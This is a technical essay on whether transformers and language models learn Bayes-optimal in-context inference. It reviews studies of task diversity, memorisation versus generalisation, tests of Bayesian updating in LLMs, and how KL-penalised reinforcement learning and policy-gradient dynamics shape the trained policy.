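In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it stops behaving like the memorising predictor. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, and each example consists of eight input numbers and their weighted sum plus noise. The network sees up to 16 examples and predicts each sum from its inputs and the earlier examples. Training reuses a fixed set of weight lists drawn from a bell curve, with fresh inputs and noise each time. For this problem the generalising predictor is ridge regression, which fits the weights to the examples while pulling them towards zero.

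The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it matched the memorising predictor, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also tested it on weight lists halfway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks it did as badly as the memorising predictor, with 1,024 it did better, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

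They then increased the amount of training without adding tasks. With fewer than roughly 16,000 tasks, this made the network more like the memorising predictor, as one would expect if it were learning the training tasks better. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor had a lower training loss.

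The transformer could have behaved this way because it had memorised its training tasks only approximately. To check, Raventós and colleagues built a memorising predictor with a blurred prior, which spreads some probability around each training task. They chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better than this predictor.

The threshold depends on the network as well as the tasks. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training, lowered the threshold. In a smaller network it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or widening them raised it, because larger networks can memorise more and so need more variety before they generalise. As the number of weights in a task rose from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold roughly doubled at each step. This is far slower than the exponential growth in the worst-case bounds for meta-RL,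 though those bounds cover a different kind of problem. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, a later study of transformers trained on linear functions, uses a different notion of task diversity and finds a similar transition from a specialised solution to a more general one.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues propose an explanation for which predictor appears and when. They trained small transformers on three kinds of problem: guessing the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far, linear regression, and classifying items. The number of training tasks ranged from 4 to 4,096. After a short initial period, each network behaved much like the memorising predictor, much like the generalising one, or somewhere between the two.

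Their account treats training as a competition between the two predictors. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but is more complex, because it needs a table of all the training tasks. The generalising predictor for the urn needs only a short rule: count the balls of each colour, add one to each count and rescale. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

γ N^(1 − α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

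N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the generalising predictor's training loss minus the memorising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each complexity by compressing a program for the predictor, together with any data it needs, and measuring the size of the result. They get the constants α, β and γ by fitting the formula to the trained networks. The log-odds convert into a weight between 0 and 1, and the formula predicts that the network's output will be the average of the two predictors' outputs with that weight.

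Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the advantage in loss builds up and the network shifts towards memorising. Adding tasks delays the shift, because the memorising predictor then needs a larger table. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time of the crossover:

N* = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1 − α)).

Since α lies between 0 and 1, the exponent is greater than 1. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in the brackets would quadruple the training time.

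With three fitted constants, the formula predicted most of the networks' outputs across 72 combinations of problem and network, each covering eleven training runs. The average R², the share of variation explained, was 0.97 for regression, agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the constants on 80% of the combinations of task number and training time and checked the predictions on the other 20%. The measure of complexity is the weakest part, because in three of the classification conditions they had to multiply the estimate for the generalising predictor by five to get a good fit.

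This account challenges the idea of a fixed threshold. Raventós and colleagues tracked how far their networks were from ridge regression and saw the distance shrink throughout training when there were enough tasks. To test whether undertraining explained the threshold, they trained the smaller network four times as long, on about a billion sequences, but the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on 256 or 512 regression tasks approached both predictors at once, but the memorising one faster. They conclude that the networks would probably switch to memorising eventually, and that the apparent threshold marks the point where the switch takes longer than anyone has trained.

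The evidence doesn't settle this, because the conclusion depends on extrapolating beyond the end of the runs. The practical difference may be small. If there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same answers, ΔL approaches zero and the predicted crossover time goes to infinity. For the second premise, on either view, a network can train for a very long time on a fixed set of tasks without becoming Bayes-optimal for them.

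### Stopping between two strategies

With a constant learning rate (the size of each weight update), the behaviour of several networks levelled off partway between the two predictors, short of the optimum, although full memorisation would have lowered the loss. Wurgaft and colleagues brought some networks closer to the optimum by gradually reducing the learning rate, but this did not work reliably. In one regression experiment it worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to build up at the start of training and failed when it took 5,000. Longer training could also end in a new plateau. The researchers could see that the networks had not reached the optimum because they knew what it was, which a developer could not tell from a flat training curve alone.

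A network partway between two Bayesian predictors need not be Bayesian itself. A coin predictor that always gives equal weight to the memorising predictor for the two coins above and the generalising predictor for all biases assigns heads–heads–tails a probability of 0.08169 and heads–tails–heads 0.08167. The difference is tiny, but a Bayesian predictor with any prior over coin biases would give both sequences exactly the same probability, because the order of independent tosses doesn't matter. The difference arises because the weights stay fixed during the sequence. A Bayesian who was unsure which prior was right would shift weight towards the one that had predicted the tosses better.

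Wurgaft and colleagues still describe in-context learning as approximately Bayesian, after allowing for a preference for simple strategies and inefficient use of data. They object to the word "non-Bayesian" in the title of the 2023 paper because ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the full bell curve of tasks. This reasonably explains the networks' behaviour, but it doesn't support the second premise, which requires the network to be near the optimum for the tasks and objective it trained on. A different prior or an added preference for simplicity changes what counts as optimal.

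### Strategies that fade

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) showed that a network can learn to adapt in context and later stop doing so. In its task, a transformer can label an item using either a labelled example in its context or what its weights store about the item. An earlier experiment had stopped after 500,000 training steps, when the network's use of context was still improving. With much longer training, this ability peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. The ability disappeared even when the context always contained an example that was enough to solve the task.

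*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) explains such changes much as the loss–complexity account does. A strategy that fits the training data better, but is perhaps harder to represent, slowly replaces one that works well on new data.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the researchers found that strategies can help each other develop as well as compete, so that one emerges for a while even though another eventually dominates. Their network ended up with a combination of using its context and recalling from its weights. They warn against assuming that a network's strategy will stay the same because it looks stable at one point in training.

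More training therefore does not always strengthen in-context adaptation. If a network can get the same score from stored answers, further training may weaken its use of feedback while its training performance improves. In that case, a test of an early checkpoint would overestimate how much the final network adapts.

### Structure that a network has to discover

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on a fresh task for every sequence, so the networks could not memorise tasks and could learn only what all the tasks had in common. They compared the networks with "informed Bayes", their term for the Bayes-optimal predictor for the full training distribution.

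Two-layer transformers predicted coin flips almost Bayes-optimally. One network was trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias. When both were tested on coins of the first type, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits, so training on the right prior helped the network almost exactly as much as knowing that prior helps a Bayesian predictor.

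A harder task uses sequences built from 16 different symbols. Each symbol stands for a pair of hidden values, one with two possibilities and one with eight, and the two values change independently. The trainer draws a new table matching symbols to pairs for every sequence and never shows it to the network. A predictor that infers the pairs has only 58 free probabilities to estimate. A simpler predictor, unstructured Bayes, treats the symbols as unrelated and has 240 to estimate, so it learns more slowly. It is also exactly Bayesian, but its prior leaves out the pairs.

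After 1,024 symbols, informed Bayes loses 0.0378 bits per prediction compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, and unstructured Bayes loses 0.124. The transformers' results follow, with two runs per setting using different random seeds.

| Network | Training sequences | Loss in run 1 (bits) | Loss in run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.1430 | 0.1335 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.1283 | 0.1199 |
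| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.1091 | 0.0751 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.1067 | 0.0563 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.0402 | 0.0397 |

The two-layer networks ended with scores close to that of unstructured Bayes, and four times as much training improved them only slightly. They may have learned to predict well for a simpler world without the pairs, but we can't prove this from the scores alone.

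With the longer training, two runs of the four-layer network differed only in random seed, but one had a Bayes gap of 0.069 bits and the other 0.019. Both scores lie between those of the two Bayesian predictors. A developer could not have predicted from the network's size or the length of its training which result a run would give.

The eight-layer networks came very close to the optimum, but their Bayes gap depended on the point in the sequence. After 256 symbols it was between 0.022 and 0.025 bits, about ten times as large as after 1,024. A comparison made only at the end of the sequence would therefore miss the stage where the network's approximation is weakest. After 256 symbols, the evidence has narrowed down the possible tables but not to a single one, so the Bayesian prediction has to average over many of them. There are about 259 million distinct tables, and Feder and Urbanke note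 that no network can go through them all.

Further tests took networks outside their training distribution. In one, networks that had trained on pairs with a known table covering 64 symbols were tested with the symbols scrambled. A Bayesian predictor that keeps using the old table can never fully recover, and the theory predicted a lasting loss of 2.237 bits per prediction. After 1,024 symbols, informed Bayes was losing 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. In another test, the rules that generate the pairs changed partway through a sequence, which never happened in training. The network kept combining old and new evidence as if nothing had changed, and its extra loss of 0.350 bits was close to the predicted 0.345.

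A network near the optimum for its training distribution therefore also makes the mistakes that follow from that distribution. Researchers could calculate these mistakes in advance from the training tasks alone, but only if they know the task distribution exactly and the network has come close to that optimum. These sequences had at most 64 symbols, and the largest network had 26 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

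### Near-optimal for which tasks?

These experiments support the second premise for small networks with enough capacity, enough training and a fresh task each time. They also show that a network that falls short can do what would be best for a different, often simpler, task distribution. The evidence is thinner for agents that act, because only the four bandit tasks of Mikulik and colleagues, among the experiments described here, involve choices that affect what the network learns next.

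The two-pull game shows why this matters when the goal is reward. A player who always takes the safe arm is Bayes-optimal for a simpler world in which every unknown arm pays out exactly half the time, so there is nothing to learn by exploring. In the real game, this player still scores almost the maximum without adapting. "Bayes-optimal for some prior" is therefore a weak description of a partly trained agent unless the prior is known, and a score near the maximum may not reveal it.

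All the networks in these experiments also started from random weights, so the experiments show a tendency to learn simple strategies first only in networks with no earlier training. A pretrained language model already has many strategies, including complex ones that would be very hard to learn from scratch. When RL begins, the easiest strategy for it to adopt may be one it already has, even if that strategy is complex.

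## What a pretrained language model already infers from context

A language model learns to adapt to new situations during pretraining, before any RL. It does so for the same mathematical reason that a well-trained coin predictor is Bayesian, with text in place of coin flips.

### Text from hidden sources

Every document in the training data has a source: an author with certain knowledge, habits and purposes, writing in a certain genre. The model sees the text but not the source. This is meta-training for prediction, with the source in place of the hidden task. The loss is also the same log-loss, so the ideal next-token predictor is again a posterior average:

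P(next token | context) = Σ_s P(s | context) P(next token | s, context).

Here *s* runs over the possible sources. If a text begins like a recipe, the posterior shifts towards people who write recipes, and the prediction shifts towards what they would write next, without any change to the model's weights.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) were the first to explain it as implicit Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In one of their examples, the prompt contains the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", and the language model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On their account, the model infers that the sentences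 come from biographies, where a nationality often follows a name.

In their theory, each document has a hidden concept that sets the probabilities of moving from one unseen state to the next. Each example in the prompt multiplies the odds of a wrong concept against the right one by the ratio of the example's likelihoods under the two concepts. If an example is typically half as likely under the wrong concept, ten examples divide that concept's odds by 1,024.

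Such prompts are unlike real documents. A biography of Einstein doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples make the prompt improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still infers the right concept if the information each example carries about it outweighs the distortion from the join. Longer examples help because they carry more information without adding joins. The proof assumes that the model fits its pretraining data exactly and that the right concept is one of those that generated the data.

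They also trained small networks on artificial documents built this way. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, but only when the documents had hidden concepts to infer. Larger networks learned more accurately from examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, so pretraining loss alone doesn't determine how well a model adapts. The theory doesn't explain this difference.

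### A prior over writers

The prior in this account covers processes that produce text, weighted by how much text each contributes. It covers tasks with rewards only where people have written about them. If a transcript of a game includes the score, the model learns to predict the score like the rest of the text, and the log-loss does not favor players who earn more.

Suppose the training data contain many transcripts of the two-pull game. Half the players always take the safe arm, and half follow the Bayes-optimal policy. An ideal predictor that chooses its moves by sampling from its predictions starts with each arm half the time. If it starts with the safe arm, the transcript looks like a cautious player's, so the predictor takes the safe arm again. Over many games, it reproduces both kinds of player in equal numbers and earns 1.104 on average, halfway between their scores of 1.10 and 1.108.

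Whenever the players act only on what the transcript shows, a perfect imitator earns exactly their average score. A prompt that describes the player as an expert can raise the score by shifting the posterior towards better players. But the imitator can't do better on average than the best players it imitates, however accurate its posterior is.

An imitator does worse when the players know something that the transcript leaves out. If they know *p*, the best it can do by this method is Thompson sampling over experts, which earns about 1.074 in the two-pull game. It must avoid a particular mistake about its own actions to do even that well.

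### When a model's own actions count as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the mistake in *Shaking the foundations* with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert has been told which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A predictor trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

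Now the predictor has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. Its choice then enters the history, where it looks just like an expert's choice, so the predictor assigns probability one to finding the prize, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

The mistake comes from one term in Bayes' rule. If an expert took action *a* and the result was *o*, the posterior over tasks is

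P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a).

If the agent chose the action itself without knowing the task, the correct posterior is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(*a*) marks an action that the agent itself set, so the middle term, the probability that an expert would have taken this action, drops out.

In the two-pull game, an imitator of experts who know *p* starts with the unknown arm 45% of the time, as the Thompson sampler does. If it treats its own pull as an expert's, it infers that *p* is above the safe arm's 0.55, and its estimate of the unknown arm's average payout rises from 0.5 to 0.775. It then pulls that arm again even after a failure, because the experts never switch. Its expected total is 1.055, which is below both the Thompson sampler's total and the 1.10 from always pulling the safe arm.

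Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar problem with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Whenever an imitator that makes the mistake pulls an arm, it treats the odds that this arm is the best as six times higher. A failure divides those odds by only three, so even a failed pull doubles them. This imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs they show. An imitator without the mistake ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three of its runs. Six runs only illustrate the effect, but the doubling explains how the imitator can settle on a wrong arm despite repeated failures.

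A language model's own tokens enter its context in the same form as everyone else's, so it can make the same mistake. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and keeps repeating this claim, however often the customer corrects it. They did not test a real language model. They expect the effect to be small when the context already makes the task clear, and large when the context is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

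An action can also be evidence about the actor. Suppose half of all authors make a mistake in 2% of their steps and the other half in 20%. An ideal predictor starts with an error rate of 11%. After it samples one mistake, the author is ten times as likely to be careless as careful, so its error rate rises to about 18%. This imitates real documents correctly, since those with one mistake tend to contain more, but it hurts problem solving because one mistake sampled by chance makes every later step less reliable.

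More text of the same kind doesn't remove the false beliefs about the task, because it records what happened after the expert's action but not what would have happened after a different one. The expert-guided training that leads to Thompson sampling avoids this problem because the expert responds to the network's own attempts, whereas pretraining on existing text has no such expert.

### Testing for coherent updating

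Real language models only approximate the ideal predictor. Nobody can calculate the true posterior for ordinary text, so researchers mostly test models on artificial data such as coin tosses.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a requirement called the martingale property. When the order of the observations carries no information, the prediction for the next observation must equal the average prediction for any later one, because a model can't learn anything on average from data it generated itself. The Bayesian coin predictor with a uniform prior meets this requirement. After one head, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it then generates another toss, its prediction rises to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or falls to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the average is still 2/3.

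Falck and colleagues gave several models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, 50 random zeros and ones and had each continue the sequence many times. They compared these continuations with those of a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior. The choice of prior hardly matters after 50 observations, as even one that strongly favours low probabilities gives almost the same benchmark. When the models added 25 numbers, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they added 100, more fell outside it.

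The models failed more clearly on other data. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 departed from the benchmark, which used a very broad prior for the mean. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The evidence against exact Bayesian inference in the models they tested is strong. But the test is demanding because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps, so they kept most continuations short. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for adding a separate Bayesian controller to AI agents. They cite later work in which the choice of prompt and procedure reduced such violations without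 eliminating them, and they still describe the updating of language models as "not, in general, Bayesian".

### Separating the prior from the updating

A model can make bad predictions because it starts from a bad prior or because it updates badly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried to separate these causes in open models with up to 12 billion weights. To measure the prior, they prompted the models for the result of a coin toss in 50 wordings and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model gave heads the higher probability. Pretrained models generally gave it 60–80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. The stated bias had more effect on instruction-tuned versions, especially when the prompt said that the coin always or never landed heads.

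Example tosses had more effect than statements. Three improved the predictions markedly, but even 100 did not eliminate the error. To study the updating, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 tosses in which the probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin fitted the models poorly. A better fit came from a version with forgetting, which multiplies the counts of earlier heads and tails by a factor γ between 0 and 1 before adding each new toss.

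If γ is 1, every toss counts equally. For lower values, the combined weight of all tosses cannot exceed that of 1/(1 − γ) fresh tosses. The table shows the fitted γ values, and the limits calculated from them, for the three models tested both before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | γ, pretrained | Limit in tosses | γ, instruction-tuned | Limit in tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
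| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to their priors and regard the updating as broadly Bayesian. The table only partly supports this. Some forgetting is reasonable if a source might change, as this one did, so a γ below 1 could reflect a prior that allows for change. A memory limited to two tosses is much harder to justify. The effect of a biased prior fades as evidence comes in, but a model with such a short memory would keep misjudging a fixed coin however many tosses it saw.

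Poor updating can also be hard to distinguish from poor counting. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a version of the coin task that delivers one toss per message and gives the running totals of heads and tails before asking for a prediction. The model can use these totals instead of remembering the individual tosses.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied a less abstract kind of belief. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from someone with a particular personality, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in character. They also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from the personality. Their formula for the log-odds of an in-character answer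 is

log-odds = b + a m + γ N^(1 − α).

The prior is *b*, the log-odds with no examples and no steering. *N* is the number of examples, *m* is the strength of the steering, and *a*, γ and α are constants. Here γ measures the strength of the evidence, not forgetting. The researchers estimated the prior and the other constants by fitting the formula to the model's answers. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on average.

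For a Bayesian who treats each example as independent evidence, α is 0, and twice as many examples carry twice as much evidence. The formula allows α above 0 because earlier work found that later examples count for less. If α were 0.5, doubling the evidence would take four times as many examples. The formula fits the model's average behaviour better than its individual responses. This fit is therefore good evidence that adaptation follows a regular curve with an identifiable starting point, but weaker evidence that each update obeys Bayes' rule.

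The choice of personalities also matters for RL. Post-training normally suppresses these answers, but fewer than 128 examples are enough to bring them back. Post-training made the instruction-tuned model less likely to give them at first, but the model can still infer a different kind of speaker from the context.

### Looking inside the model

*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) looked for signs of Bayesian inference in vectors from the last layer of several open models. When the prompts covered a single subject, two directions accounted for roughly 70–95% of the variation in these vectors, and position along the main direction tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token.

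They then gave the models zero to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", and calculated how uncertain a Bayesian with a uniform prior would be after each set. As the examples accumulated, the models' internal states moved along the main direction in line with the calculated uncertainty. The researchers chose the uniform prior rather than estimating the models' own.

To test whether the models use this direction, Agarwal and colleagues removed it from a small model, Pythia-410M. This disrupted the internal pattern, but the model's Bayesian-like behaviour did not deteriorate correspondingly. They conclude that the direction is a readout of uncertainty, not the only place where the model computes it. Mikulik and colleagues could also read Bayesian quantities from the memory of untrained networks, which is a reason for similar caution.

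Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured a much simpler prior, the frequency of each token in ordinary text. A model with no useful context can do little better than guess common words. They found that a single direction in a model's output layer largely encodes these frequencies, which lets them write its predictions as

P(token | context) ∝ P(token's overall frequency)^λ × (contribution of the context).

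λ is the weight given to the frequencies, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect). In tests on 200 encyclopaedia passages, λ fell as the context grew but stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words. When the text switched from one article to another, λ jumped and then fell again. λ therefore depends on how informative the context is, not just on its length.

Liu and colleagues then compared pretrained models with 13 versions post-trained for reasoning or mathematics, measuring λ late in each passage. Twelve of the versions relied less on word frequency than their base models did. Among the versions trained with RL, the reduction ranged from 2.5% in a small Qwen model to 47% in a small Gemma model, where λ fell from 0.82 to 0.44. The exception, a mathematics model, relied on frequency 12% more than its base.

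Lower reliance may help with reasoning. Reducing λ by 35% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct removed 14% of its errors on school mathematics problems. All nine models in a wider test improved at their best setting, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant.

These results show that post-training changes how a model combines background statistics with context, even on text unrelated to the training. They don't show that the model has moved closer to Bayes-optimal prediction, because the best weight for word frequency depends on the information in the context, and a prior over single tokens is much narrower in scope than a prior over authors or tasks.

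### Good beliefs and poor choices

To act well, a model must also collect useful evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues tested this skill separately from the ability to draw conclusions in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026). A player presses buttons from a set of four, some of which are temporarily unavailable in each round. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the odd one out. Each button is equally likely to be the odd one, so the correct prior for each is 1/4.

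The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed all 100 of their games succeeded in about 61%, and the best language models did about as well. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have succeeded if they had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence they collected. This shows how much of the shortfall was due to poor conclusions and how much to poor choices of button.

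People lost 5.8 percentage points through the conclusions they drew and 1.5 through their choice of evidence. Models that reasoned at length lost 2.9 points through their conclusions and 5.1 through their choice of evidence, and every model chose evidence less well than people did. Across the eight models tested with both little and extended reasoning, the extra reasoning cut the loss from conclusions by 10.9 points and the loss from choice of evidence by only 3.0.

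More thinking time does not explain the difference. One model, gpt-oss-20b, spent more tokens on choosing buttons than on its final answer, but improved less at choosing. These reasoning models had already been post-trained, so the weakness is not limited to models that have only been pretrained. The weakness fits the theory of imitation, in which a predictor can have an accurate posterior and still use it poorly when acting, but the experiment doesn't establish that imitation is the cause.

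### What RL inherits

RL fine-tuning therefore starts with a model that can already learn much from its context. The networks of Mikulik and colleagues had to acquire this ability during meta-training, so their adaptation was evidence of the effect of that training. When a fine-tuned language model adapts to feedback, much of the ability may come from pretraining. If so, its adaptation is weak evidence that RL has brought it close to the optimum for the training reward.

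The model also starts RL with habits that helped it predict text, whether or not they earn reward. It may reproduce the average author's choices, or continue in a direction because it has already taken a step that way. RL can correct such habits because it trains the model on its own actions and their results. For example, a model that relies too much on its own guesses will lose reward whenever they are wrong.

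This correction applies only to situations that arise in training, and it is weak where the habit barely lowers the score. In the two-pull game, the imitator that plays like a cautious player half the time scores only 0.004 below the Bayes-optimal score, so reward alone puts very little pressure on it to change.

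## How the RL objective and the starting model determine the outcome

The argument's fourth premise is that RL runs far enough to bring a pretrained model close to the Bayes-optimal policy. The first obstacle is a KL penalty in the training objective, which makes even the best possible policy a compromise between the reward and the reference model. Without the penalty, the best policy is the same for every starting model, but some models can take many thousands of times longer than others to reach it.

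### The optimum with a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response *y*, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for the same response, and r(y) the reward. Training with a KL penalty of weight β maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. The optimum is

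π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z, and substitute the result into J. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero only when π equals π*, so only π* maximizes the objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same optimum with calculus.

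By the formula, if one strategy earns Δ more reward than the alternative, training to the optimum adds Δ/β to the log-odds of using it. For example, a strategy might appear in one in a million of the reference model's responses and earn 1 more than everything else. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which brings its probability to only 2.2%. With β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the probability is 99.8%. The probability is one half at β = 0.072. A modest change in β can therefore move the fully trained model from rarely using the best strategy to almost always using it.

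When exploring has only a small advantage, the optimum stays closer to the starting model. The imitator from the previous section chooses each arm half the time on the first pull of the two-pull game, and exploring earns it 0.0083 more than playing safe. With β = 0.1, the optimum explores 52% of the time, so even a model trained to the optimum of its actual objective would play much as it did before RL. β would have to be about 0.001 for exploration to be nearly certain.

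*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same formula for an agent's whole trajectories. In games of chance, applying the formula to trajectories would also make lucky pulls more probable, which no player can do. The calculation above avoids this by applying the formula to the player's first choice and using expected totals as the rewards.

A flat reward curve under a KL penalty also does not necessarily mean that the model has reached the highest reward it can. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on dialogue and programming tasks. With a fixed KL penalty, both the reward and the distance from the reference model soon levelled off. Both kept rising when they replaced the penalty with a method in which the reference model corrects faulty responses and the trained model learns from the corrections,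 so the earlier plateau was not the highest reward the model could reach.

### Two meanings of "Bayesian"

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood, and the optimum as the posterior. On this view, RL with a KL penalty is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by looking for the closest distribution a model can represent. Fan calls the optimum a Gibbs posterior, which comes from a generalisation of Bayes' rule in which a score can replace the likelihood.

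A Bayes-optimal agent updates a posterior over tasks while it acts, using what it observes. Korbak and colleagues use "Bayesian" in a different sense. They describe a posterior over responses that training produces, with the reward standing in for evidence. The developer sets the strength of this evidence by choosing β, and halving β has the same effect as counting every reward twice.

A policy can be Bayesian in either sense without being Bayesian in the other. The policy of the player who explores 52% of the time is an exact posterior in Korbak and colleagues' sense, but it isn't Bayes-optimal for the game. Fan derives both kinds of posterior separately within one framework, one from the distribution of tasks and the other from the reward. The equivalence between penalised RL and Bayesian inference therefore doesn't support the claim that RL makes a model Bayes-optimal, and even counts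 against it, because the penalised optimum generally falls short of the maximum reward.

### Without a penalty, the path depends on the start

If β is zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the responses with the highest expected reward, whatever probability the reference model gave them. Korbak and colleagues regard this as a defect, which they call distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward, because nothing in the objective favors variety. But the theorem about Bayes-optimality requires this objective.

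*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several projects that improved performance by dropping the penalty for moving away from the reference model, as well as large-scale training recipes that keep it. Without the penalty, a model can still stay close to its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. A short run without a penalty may therefore produce much the same model as a longer run with one.

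To see how the start affects the path, suppose a model uses a strategy with probability p = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where training adjusts *z*, and the strategy earns 1 more than the alternative. Expected reward then rises with *p*, and the slope of *p* with respect to *z* is p(1 − p). Plain gradient ascent moves *z* at a rate equal to the slope:

dz/dt = p(1 − p).

While *p* is tiny, *z* changes very slowly. Integrating the equation shows that *p* takes about 1/*p*₀ units of time to reach one half, where *p*₀ is the starting probability. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of each step by the change in the output probabilities instead of the change in *z*. This cancels the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so *z* rises at a constant rate and *p* reaches one half in about ln(1/*p*₀) units of time.

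| Starting probability | Time to one half, plain gradient | Time to one half, natural gradient | Responses needed for an even chance of seeing the strategy once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 13 | 2.2 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 108 | 4.6 | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14 | 690,000 |

The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so only comparisons within a column mean much. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) likewise explains that plain policy gradient is slow when the best action has near-zero probability.

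With more than two strategies, training can start in the wrong direction. Each update pushes a strategy in proportion to how often the policy already uses it, so a decent strategy that is common can get ahead of a better one that is rare. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action starts at 5%, the second best at 1% and the worst at 94%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy drifts towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The probability of the best action falls before it rises. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the same two stages for language models and suggests that prolonged training may eventually reach the rare strategy.

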